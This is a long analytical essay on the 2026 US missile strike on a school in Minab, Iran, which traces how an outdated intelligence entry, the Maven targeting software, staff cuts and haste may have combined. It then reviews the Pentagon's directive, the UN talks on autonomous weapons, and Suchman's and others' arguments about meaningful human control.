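On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class and killed more than 150 people. US officials have told reporters that military records still listed the building as part of a naval base. The target had apparently been on file for years, unlike the thousands of names Lavender gave Israeli officers, which had never been on a target list. Much of the early debate was about whether an AI model had picked the school. The writer Kevin Baker thinks people should have asked how a school had passed so many stages of review.

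### The school and the dead

The school stands beside a compound of a naval missile brigade of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026) reports that its pupils included children of IRGC personnel and children from poor local families. The building used to be inside the compound. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Amnesty's satellite images show a wall appeared between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016.

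Amnesty International concluded that guided weapons directly hit the school and 12 structures in the compound. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council agreed that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", according to an Associated Press report in The Korea Times, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The missiles probably went where somebody had aimed them, so in Suchman's terms the strike was precise but the target was not valid.

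Early American reports, such as Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), gave higher death tolls than most later investigators did. News organisations differ on the toll that Iranian state media reported. The AP puts it at 168 dead in total, while a CNN report in Egypt Independent puts it at 168 children and 14 adults. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's figures, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the UN mission's. Airwars (2026) last updated its count in October.

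| Who counted | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| NPR, March (Michigan Public) | at least 165 | many |
| The Intercept, March | at least 175 | most |
| Iranian state media, according to the AP | 168 | most |
| Iranian state media, according to CNN | 182 | 168 |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | over 120 |
| UN mission | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars, October | at least 157 | the vast majority |

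The figures of 156 and 157 are probably the best, since several investigators arrived at them. But Amnesty, Airwars and the mission may have used some of the same Iranian lists as the prosecutor, which would make their agreement weaker confirmation.

### An old entry and a missed correction

The outdated data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, according to a New York Times report summarised in Schwartz's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*. Baker writes in Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* that nobody had updated the database since at least 2013. If Amnesty has dated the wall correctly, the entry may have been accurate when somebody last checked it.

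Newer information was available. Bloomberg investigated the strike with the help of officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises Bloomberg's findings in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The Decoder describes a Los Angeles Times report that also blames a missed note and unconnected systems.

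Three CNN sources described a more deliberate failure, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that people ignored repeated warnings for "expediency".

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent civilian deaths. In Erfan's summary, the department lost about 90 per cent of them, and Central Command, which ran the war, had its team cut from ten people to one. Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site before the strike.

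### What the UN mission concluded

In a report dated 14 September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), from the UN's news service in Global Issues, describes the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack. EconoTimes quotes a different crime, "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

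The mission also said that American forces had relied on insufficiently verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to a Reuters report published by Ynet, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). It considered this reckless rather than merely negligent, because the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

The report of a commander is compatible with the outdated entry, because a recent tip could have given planners a reason to attack the compound, and the old entry would have listed this building as part of it. But the mission worked from interviews, satellite images, video and documents, and the US government did not answer its requests for information. Its findings about the building are therefore stronger than its findings about what American officers knew.

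### Maven's part and the unpublished inquiry

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common kind of human mistake in war. In September, Bloomberg's sources gave software a larger role. They said that the Maven Smart System had recommended the site for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command personnel had trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Some personnel reportedly expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab.

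Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target to "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". The addition does not prove that the earlier version malfunctioned, because a company can add a feature that nobody had ordered before. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them.

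If these accounts are right, some of the staff thought the software was checking the records, while the company thought this was the military's job. Most of the specialists who might have checked them had lost their posts.

David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. This is consistent with Bloomberg's account, which describes Maven as informing a human decision. But *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses had told Congress a month earlier that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

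The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. An anonymous official told the AP that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to CNN, investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and the command then wanted to look further because the failures went back years. Its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported growing pressure from Congress. Bloomberg wrote in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections of 3 November.

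### The Maven Smart System on screen

The version of Maven that American forces used in Iran does far more than the image-labelling program analysts first tried in 2017. Baker pieced together how it works from Palantir's demonstrations, conference talks and teaching material for soldiers. Operators used to work across eight or nine systems and move each detection between them by hand to build the case for a target. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one program.

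The operator sees a map with layers of data. With three clicks, the operator turns a point on the map into a formal detection and sends it to a board like those offices use to manage projects. Each column on the board is a stage of the targeting process, and targets move from left to right. For each target, the software ranks the available combinations of weapon and launching platform, and an officer selects one. Depending on who is using the system, the target then goes to another officer for approval or straight to execution.

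Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has called Maven an "abstraction layer", a programmers' term for software that hides complexity. This is usually helpful, but in a target file the complexity includes who described the building, when, and on what evidence. An approving officer might see a building that an analyst checked yesterday and one that nobody has examined since 2013 as similar entries in the same column. No outsider knows what the school's entry looked like, so it is unclear whether this happened at Minab.

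The demonstrations also concern new detections, whereas the school was already on file. In March, investigators had not yet worked out how the DIA's old data reached Central Command. No one has publicly explained at which stage the school entered Maven or how many people handled it there.

### A thousand decisions an hour

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began testing Maven in 2020 in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The first was a tabletop war game in a basement at Fort Bragg. Later ones used live weapons across several states, with Palantir's engineers working alongside the soldiers. The organisers compared their results with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when about 2,000 people had worked on targeting. In the exercises, 20 soldiers handled the same volume of work. By 2024 the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which allows

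3,600 seconds / 1,000 = 3.6 seconds per decision.

If 20 people share the work, each has 20 × 3.6 = 72 seconds.

The removal of drudgery alone does not easily explain how 20 people could do the targeting work that occupied 2,000 in 2003. Supporters can answer that much of the old work was mundane. Jack Shanahan, a general who oversaw Maven, said that intelligence analysts spent 80 per cent of their time on mundane tasks. If this was also true of the 2003 targeting staff, and software took over all of those tasks, the remaining work would still have occupied 400 people. An army that does it with 20 has also automated, hurried or dropped 95 per cent of that remaining work. The comparison is rough, because the analysts Shanahan described mostly watched drone video.

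Baker writes that nobody was going to look the school up on the internet "at a thousand decisions an hour", but that figure was a goal from an exercise. In the first 24 hours of the war, American and Israeli forces struck just over 1,000 targets, or about 42 an hour. At that rate, each member of a team of 20 would have had almost half an hour per target, compared with 72 seconds at a thousand an hour. Neither estimate is better than the other, because nobody has published the size of the real team or the number of proposed targets it rejected. Bloomberg's report that the lists took minutes rather than hours is better evidence of haste.

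### Baker on the language model and the organisation

In the days after the strike, much of the public argument was about Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was available inside Maven. Baker thinks this distracted most people from asking who had decided to shorten the kill chain and to treat deliberation as delay. He draws on the STS scholar Morgan Ames, who has written about "charismatic" technologies, which attract so much attention that supporters and critics alike put them at the centre of every argument. According to Baker, older programs for computer vision and combining sensor data find the targets, and Palantir added language models only in late 2024, to summarise documents and answer questions. He argues that calling the strike an "AI problem" lets the people who made those decisions avoid responsibility.

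Baker is probably too categorical about Claude. The New York Times reported that the model worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets, while The Decoder writes that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Even a model that only summarises files could matter if it left out the date of a record. But the mistake about the school was in the records before language models of this kind existed, and nothing public suggests that Claude introduced it.

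Baker argues more broadly that any organisation that runs on rules needs people who notice when a case does not fit them. But if the organisation admitted that its results depend on their discretion, its rules would look like suggestions, and it would lose the authority it gets from seeming to follow them. People therefore exercise judgment while appearing only to apply the rules. Baker calls this the "bureaucratic double bind". Because this judgment is not part of the official procedure, reformers can mistake it for inefficiency and remove it.

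Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, admires how scout bees pass on information without weekly reports or meetings. Baker replies that meetings gave people a chance to notice when a category no longer fitted, and he cites slower British-led shifts in 2003 as evidence that delay can prevent mistakes. Suchman made a similar point about the plan built into a photocopier's help system.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

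Baker's best example comes from NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, long before Maven. Baker summarises the account of its targeting in *Information Technology and Military Power* by Jon Lindsay, who served as a US Navy intelligence officer during the war.

General Wesley Clark, who commanded the campaign, had demanded 2,000 targets. The CIA put together only one nomination in the whole war, for a Yugoslav government procurement agency in Belgrade. Its analysts had the procurement agency's street address but no coordinates, so they tried to work out the position from three outdated maps. They were off by 440 metres and mistakenly selected the Chinese embassy, which had recently moved there. The State Department knew about the move, but the military's database of facilities still had the embassy's old address. The attack killed three Chinese journalists.

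Reviewers had passed the target because each relied on the previous check. The supporting documents added to the file all repeated one mistake and, in Lindsay's words, "created the illusion of multiple validations". He calls this circular reporting. On the night of the attack, an intelligence analyst telephoned headquarters to say he had doubts. When asked specifically about collateral damage, he could not put a concern into words, and the attack went ahead. The procedure allowed for concerns about collateral damage but apparently not for a suspicion that this was the wrong building.

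Bayes' rule shows how much depends on whether the reviews are independent:

odds after a check = odds before × P(passes, given a valid target) / P(passes, given a mistaken target).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds that a target is valid start at 9 to 1, and that each review approves every valid target and a fifth of the mistaken ones. One approval raises the odds to 45 to 1, and three independent approvals raise them to 1,125 to 1. But if all three reviewers consult the database that contains the mistake, they approve mistaken targets as readily as valid ones, and the odds stay at 9 to 1. An officer who sees three approvals in the file still has good reason to think the odds are much better than that.

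Something similar may have happened at Minab. In both cases, part of the American government had information that would have corrected the mistake, but the reviewers did not look where it was kept. Anyone who checked the school against the DIA's entry would have found it listed as a military building, however many times they checked. Google Maps would have been a better check because it showed the school and did not depend on the DIA.

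### Stale data without AI

The Belgrade bombing is also good evidence against blaming Maven. Old maps, an out-of-date database and reviewers who relied on one another were enough to cause the bombing of the wrong building without any machine learning. The traditional reviews that Baker wants to protect did not catch the mistake there. Haste also cannot explain most of the time that the school stayed on file. After the wall went up, the DIA had about ten years before the war to correct the entry, and the analyst's 2019 finding never reached the people who needed it.

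Software and speed could still have made such a mistake more likely to kill someone. The expected number of strikes on wrongly listed sites is

targets attacked × share with outdated entries × share of those that reviewers miss.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of database entries are dangerously outdated. If forces attack 100 targets and careful reviewers miss a fifth of the bad entries, the expected number of mistaken strikes is 100 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2. If forces attack 1,000 targets and hurried reviewers miss three-fifths, it is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.6 = 6. The second case produces 30 times as many mistakes from an equally bad database, with no error by the software. The larger number of targets accounts for a factor of ten and the weaker review for a factor of three.

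There is good evidence that Maven helped produce target lists faster. The evidence that faster work weakened the review at Minab comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may prefer to blame a machine or a deadline. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, was speaking about these systems in general when he told O'Connor that operators have very little time to examine each target. Baker blames speed for the failure of 50 strikes recommended by Marc Garlasco, who ran the Pentagon's targeting of Iraqi leaders in 2003. None of the strikes killed the intended person, but the intelligence was bad, and a slower team with the same intelligence might have missed too.

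The interface could have contributed by hiding the age of the entry, or by giving staff the impression that the software had checked it. CNN's report complicates this explanation, if it is true that people received an alert to verify the intelligence again and used their discretion to carry on. It would also conflict with Baker's claim that Palantir has built a bureaucracy that "runs exactly as written", because a system that ran as written would have stopped at the alert. Bloomberg's sources, by contrast, complained that Maven had raised no flag. They may have meant a different program, or a different kind of warning, since detecting that an entry is old is much easier than detecting a playground.

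The alerts would be stronger evidence of an organisational problem if they were common. If hundreds of first-day targets had old entries, officers could not have heeded every alert and kept to the schedule, and another officer would probably have clicked past the school's alert too. If only a few targets had old entries, ignoring the school's alert looks much more like a lapse by particular people.

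The effect of the staff cuts is easier to separate from that of the software. Ten specialists sharing 1,000 targets over an eight-hour day would have had just under five minutes for each, while the single person left at Central Command would have had less than 30 seconds. Five minutes may have been long enough to open a recent satellite image, and the specialists could have started checking targets before the war. Restoring the team would have given the school a better chance of being spared, even with no change to Maven.

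On the public evidence, the mistake depended on the outdated entry and could probably have happened without the software. The pace of the first day and the loss of specialists likely removed the last good chances to correct it, though this is unproven.

### What the Pentagon's records could show

Maven and the systems around it presumably keep logs, so investigators could test these explanations much better than they could at Kunduz or Uruzgan.

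| Record | What would implicate speed or the interface | What would point elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the school's approval as a target | Officers approved it in the rush before the war | Officers approved it years earlier, and nobody looked again |
| Log of who opened its file, and for how long | Reviewers spent seconds or minutes on it | Reviewers spent an hour on it but used only the DIA's data |
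| The screen as reviewers saw it | The age of the entry was hidden or hard to find | A clear date or alert appeared, and someone dismissed it |
| Other first-day targets with old entries | Reviewers caught more of them when they had more time | Reviewers missed just as many when they had more time |

Comparing the school with other targets would be the most informative, because one case is not enough to tell whether extra time usually helps. It would also require the Pentagon to find out what it had hit elsewhere. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, since an armed force that does not assess its strikes cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

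The same records would help to judge Palantir's new function for re-examining intelligence. The function could catch a mistake like the one at Minab if it compares a target with recent satellite images, business listings and notes like the analyst's from 2019, but it will only add another approval if it checks just the database that contains the mistake.

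## International and Pentagon rules on human control of weapons

The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify a target. Neither that law nor the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons specifies how long an officer must spend on an entry like the Minab school's, or what evidence the officer must look at. Diplomats at the UN have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules. In 2016 Lucy Suchman told those diplomats that no machine could obey the law on whom forces may attack. Progress in AI has made part of her argument outdated, but her point about how little time people have to judge has become more important.

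### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and the Biden administration revised it in January 2023. It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them.

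The directive does not define "appropriate", just as nobody has defined the "affirmative human decision" that American law requires of missile defences. One argument for leaving the word open is that a ship's crew facing an incoming missile cannot deliberate for as long as a colonel watching two stuck fuel trucks, so a single standard would be either impossible for the crew to meet or far too low for the colonel. But the requirement applies to a weapon's design. A developer can meet it by building a weapon that allows careful judgment, and a headquarters can then give one officer too many targets to judge carefully.

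The directive's wording may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a summary of Washington Post reporting by the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

### A definition without a minimum

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols restrict landmines, blinding lasers and other arms. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). That left open whether the instrument would be binding.

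The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. It defines the weapons it covers as "one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with deadly results "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Earlier drafts had required the components to be integrated. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari explains what this change might do. A weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the older wording would have excluded the station. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and any of several launchers may fire. These roles can change from one attack to the next, so it is not always possible to say in advance what belongs to the weapon system. The chair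 of the talks maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old.

Sari's close reading leads to something like the STS view that the unit of analysis is the whole arrangement. But the combination described in the diplomats' definition contains only weapons and technology. The definition mentions a person only as someone who does not intervene, and it sets no minimum for what counts as intervening. A state could argue that an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds has intervened, so the definition does not cover the arrangement.

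### What states removed in 2026

The draft that the experts took into their last session was more demanding. Earlier in the year, the text had called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026). The July draft listed measures for putting human judgment and control into practice, and required the weapons' functions to be adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC urged states to keep these provisions in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

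American and Russian diplomats then rewrote much of the text in the final 15 hours, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026). They had the words "predictable and reliable" deleted. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that they also forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Each of the two delegations brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered the result a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

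Tan notes that several of the deleted provisions resembled ones in the Pentagon's own directive. The American delegation may have objected only to making them international rules, or the administration may intend to remove them from the directive too. The revised directive should show which explanation is right.

The treaty's parties met in November to decide what to do with the report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a dispute over wording on the last night. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

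The experts will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference defended the outcome as a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

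Campaigners added the word "meaningful" to "human control" to rule out the idea that any oversight at all counts as control. In 2015 the defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre identified three components in how people used the phrase: operators make informed and conscious decisions; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the attack is lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, along with the operators' training, make control effective. These components are much more specific than the word "appropriate", though a drafter would still have to decide how much information is enough.

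### Suchman's testimony in Geneva

On 12 April 2016, at one of the informal expert meetings that preceded the formal talks, Suchman spoke about weapons that select human targets. She began with rules. A soldier ordered to fire only at people who pose a threat must still judge on the spot whether a man running towards a checkpoint is attacking it or fleeing from something else. Suchman does not consider this vagueness a defect, because it allows one rule to serve in situations that the people who wrote it could not foresee, as long as those following it have the necessary skills.

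She argued that a machine can direct itself only if its designers have specified unambiguously when it should act. To build a lawful weapon, they would need such a specification of who may be attacked, and the law does not contain one. In her summary, the 1949 Geneva Convention calls for "common sense", and a 1977 protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. A camera might recognise uniforms, but many fighters do not wear them. Face recognition needs an existing database to match against, and profiles of suspicious behaviour produce false alarms. She concluded that nobody can translate the principle of distinction into code, and that autonomous weapons that target people therefore violate the law and states should prohibit them.

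She did not think testing could solve this problem. She drew on David Parnas, a computer scientist who criticised the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1980s American plan to defend against nuclear missiles. Tests can show that a program meets its specification, but engineers need repeated trials in conditions very close to real use to find out whether the specification suits the world. She thought such trials were impossible for complex and deadly weapons.

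The step about civilians wrongly treats the negative definition as an obstacle to programming. If a program could recognise every combatant, it could classify everyone else as a civilian. Recognising combatants is hard, however, because a fighter may dress and drive like his neighbours, and civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. The protocol also counts a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian, and somebody has to judge how much doubt is enough.

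Suchman also excluded defensive weapons that respond to unambiguous signals from an approaching uncrewed device. The Tornado shootdown shows that this boundary is hard to draw. The Patriot's software displayed an aircraft with two men aboard as a missile, and the signal looked unambiguous to the Patriot crew.

### Programs that learn

Her claim about designers no longer describes how engineers build AI. Maven learned to recognise trucks from labelled examples rather than from a written definition. Language models can apply a loosely worded rule to a case not described to them in advance, give reasons, and identify what further information would change their answer. In 2016 Suchman saw no evidence of progress in giving machines situational awareness. Her chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* largely repeats this assessment, which is out of date as a general statement about machines.

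A narrower question is whether machines can apply the principle of distinction in combat. A model that correctly analyzes a written scene may do badly with infrared video of people trying to deceive it. Suchman rightly stresses that opponents work hard to defeat any assumption about their behavior.

She answered the point about learning in a footnote. In 2016 she wrote that learning programs still rely on "specified data formats" rather than "open-ended horizons of input". In the 2025 version, she replaced the first phrase with "datasets", which makes sense because models now accept text, pictures and sound in almost any mixture. She still claims that a program works from what people have collected for it, while a soldier can notice something nobody thought to record.

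This is a good reply when a soldier at a checkpoint can question the driver, look under the tarpaulin or wait, but it is much less convincing when the target is far away. Colonel Klein had black spots on a screen and one informant, and the screeners in Florida had a video feed and a map. They had far more experience of life than any targeting program of the time, but their view of the people below was as limited as the camera's. In these cases, much of the difference Suchman finds between humans and machines is a difference between being there and watching from a distance.

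Some of her claims therefore depend on what AI cannot do, and others would survive even if it could do a great deal more.

| Suchman's claim | Does it depend on the limits of AI? | How it stands now |
|---|---|---|
| Designers must specify when a machine should act | Yes | Outdated for programs that learn |
| Machines have made no progress in situational awareness | Yes | Outdated in general, still open for combat |
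| Tests cannot reproduce real use | Partly | Still a serious problem, above all against enemies who adapt |
| A rule leaves its own application open | No | True for a machine that interprets the rule as well |
| Sensors cannot reliably tell fighters from civilians | Partly | Better analysis helps, but people watching screens face the same problem |
| Faster automation leaves people less time to judge | No | More pressing as software improves |

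The case for a ban based on the first two claims weakens as models improve. If a program proved better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians, the principle of distinction would become an argument for using it, as Robert Work hoped. Suchman puts the burden of proof on the weapons' supporters and asks for more than general claims of progress, which is fair given the harm a mistake can do. But she also says her argument rests on evidence rather than principle, so new evidence could overturn it. This is hard to reconcile with her belief that the problem is unsolvable.

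The claim about time is safer because it would hold even if the software never misread an image. Commanders have more reason to speed up a process when its software works well.

### Can human judgment be irreplaceable?

The diplomats had sent the speakers questions, including one about the role of human judgment in targeting. Suchman replied that it is "key, and irreplaceable" in identifying lawful human targets. Yet the same paper attributes autonomy to configurations of people and technologies rather than to individuals, so it is puzzling that one part of the configuration should be irreplaceable. A critic could say that she treats agency as distributed when she discusses machines, but locates it in the human when she needs to justify a ban.

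The two statements can be reconciled. Suchman can hold that lawful targeting needs a person's judgment and that the configuration determines whether the person is able to exercise any, just as a fair trial needs a judge but also needs the judge to hear both sides. Her other answers fit this reading. Asked how to define the required level of human control, she wrote that it depends on "the possibility of making a deliberative judgment" about whether targets are lawful. That possibility depends on the time, evidence and orders a person has been given.

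One reason to require human judgment is that machines judge badly, but better software could remove that reason. It would not remove Suchman's second reason, that an arrangement should preserve human responsibility and accountability. (Whether spreading agency over a configuration weakens legal liability is a separate problem.) But accountability does not obviously require a person to examine every target. Davidovic's operator, who draws a box on a map on good evidence and lets the drones search it, could also answer for the result. The reconciliation therefore preserves the claim that people must remain answerable for attacks, but it does not establish that only a person can identify a lawful target.

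### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, proposed a scale of human control in 2014. Suchman uses it in her 2025 chapter. The examples on the right come from the cases already described.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person considers and selects the target and starts the attack | Kunduz |
| 2 | A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them | Lavender, if officers used it only as one source among several |
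| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve it | Lavender, as Abraham's sources describe it |
| 4 | A program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto it | The Patriot in automatic mode |
| 5 | A program selects the target and attacks without human involvement | The Harpy |

Suchman thinks only level 1, and possibly level 2, meets the minimum conditions for meaningful control. If the testimony from Gaza about what reviewers did is accurate, the use of Lavender falls at level 3, below that minimum. The Israeli military says that analysts examine each target independently and that Lavender only helps to cross-reference intelligence, which would put its use at level 2 or even level 1.

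The scale is less helpful for judging how much control the reviewers had. According to the sources, after about two weeks the army stopped requiring a fuller check and had reviewers confirm only that the target was male. The level stayed at 3 throughout because an officer still had to approve each name, even though the approval now involved little checking. The scale also leaves out the officers who lowered Lavender's threshold and the commanders who set the number of permitted civilian deaths, although they had more influence over who died than the reviewers did.

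The Kunduz airstrike shows the opposite problem. Klein selected the target himself, without software, and had plenty of time, but he was wrong about the crowd. Sharkey's levels describe how people and software divide the work, so a level 1 attack can still rest on one informant's word.

### Three limits on the person in control

The political theorist Elke Schwarz described three limits to meaningful human control in a 2018 essay for the ICRC's blog. The first is cognitive, since people who work with a fast and seemingly authoritative machine tend to defer to it and find it hard to stay alert. The second is knowledge, because a person cannot take in all the data behind a recommendation or see how the software weighed it. The third is time, because a machine that finds and selects targets quickly leaves people little opportunity to step in.

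The limits compound one another. For a mistaken target,

P(reviewer stops the attack) = P(evidence of the mistake is within reach) × P(reviewer notices it in time) × P(reviewer can refuse),

where each probability assumes that the previous condition is met. If the evidence is within reach for only one mistaken target in five, a reviewer with unlimited time and full authority will still stop no more than a fifth of the mistaken attacks.

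Schwarz doubts that meaningful control of autonomous weapons is possible. The cases support a more qualified view. The captain of the USS Sides held his fire during a fast-moving encounter, and Captain Cowan looked at the Uruzgan video and advised against an airstrike. Neither man was working with a program that selected targets, so their example does not refute her, but it shows that people can resist a shared misreading under pressure. An army can also relax some limits more than others. The crew of a missile battery may never have more than seconds, but Lavender's reviewers were short of time because of a procedure that a commander could have changed.

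### Control over going to war

In her 2025 chapter, Suchman finds a shortcoming in her own testimony and in the demand for meaningful human control. Both cover how people should operate weapons in a war but leave out whether the war should be fought. She wants to extend human control to the decision to go to war, and to include everyone in whose name a government fights.

Her example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked a memo in which a senior US National Security Agency official asked for help monitoring the communications of UN delegates. The Americans wanted information that could give them "an edge" in winning Security Council support for the war. The Observer published the memo on 2 March, and the invasion began later that month despite huge protests around the world. Prosecutors charged Gun with breaking the Official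 Secrets Act but dropped the case in 2004, after her lawyer threatened to use it to challenge the legal basis of the war in court.

Suchman therefore proposes that international institutions should be able to hold governments to account for starting wars as well as for how they fight them, and that meaningful control should include refusing to use a weapon at all in an illegal war. Following the philosopher Judith Butler, she adds that the image of precise and controllable weapons helps make wars seem legitimate. She still calls the campaign for human control over autonomous weapons vital, but she thinks the idea that reason can control war is part of the problem.

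Her proposal is also harder to carry out than she suggests, as the Iraq war shows. The US Congress authorised the war in October 2002, and the House of Commons voted for it by 412 to 149 in March 2003. Elected representatives were in the loop, but most of them depended on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction that came from the governments asking for their approval, and that intelligence was wrong. They were a little like an officer who knows a target only by its label on a screen, though they had months to ask questions and full authority to refuse, and many voted against the war. The control provided by a parliamentary vote can also be nominal, so democratic control would also need independent information.

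### What a treaty drafter could use

Weapons rules drafted in Geneva could not depend on whether a war is legal. The UN Charter governs the decision to use force, while humanitarian law governs how both sides fight and binds them equally, whoever started the war. If the rules on human control applied differently to lawful and unlawful sides, each government would declare itself the lawful one, and civilians would lose protection.

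Other parts of Suchman's work would fit into a treaty. Her test of whether someone can make a deliberative judgment suggests requirements that an inspector could check, such as minimum staffing for a given number of targets, evidence independent of the software's recommendation, and a right to refuse without punishment. A treaty could also require a named official to approve the score at which a program marks someone and the number of civilian deaths that commanders may accept. Governments could report those decisions to their parliaments, at least in closed session. This is much less than democratic control over going to war, but it would give elected representatives specific decisions to question. In a war like the one in Gaza, it would also apply to the people whose choices mattered most.

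The ICRC instead tries to reduce the need for judgment. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is very unlikely to become a civilian object, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of commuters by the afternoon. This restriction is consistent with Suchman's view that autonomous systems are reliable only where people can specify and stabilise the conditions in advance. The reasoning still applies as AI improves, because it does not depend on machines being unable to recognise a bus.

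The ICRC's two rules would not cover Lavender or Maven, because both are decision-support systems. Requirements about staff, evidence and the right to refuse could apply to them, but only if states extended the talks beyond weapons that act without human intervention. Any one of the 128 parties could block that extension. A defence ministry could adopt the same requirements in its own directive without other states' agreement.

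## What the cases share, where they differ and what rival explanations say

Guaranteeing reviewers more time, independent evidence and a right to refuse would prevent mistaken strikes only if people had lacked those things. The six cases allow a rough check of whether they had. In the table, the Tornado represents the Patriot shootdowns and the Barisha raid represents Project Maven. The "decisive classification" is the judgment that made an aircraft, a crowd, a person or a building a target.

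| Case | Time to judge | Information shown | Power to refuse | Decisive classification | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | A missile symbol and no IFF reply | Yes | The Patriot's software, using broad preset criteria | No |
| Kunduz, 2009 | Over an hour of video | Infrared dots and one informant's word | Yes for Klein, little for the pilots | The German command post | No |
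| Uruzgan, 2010 | About three and a half hours | Radio reports, but no video | Yes | The air controller and drone crew, by radio | No |
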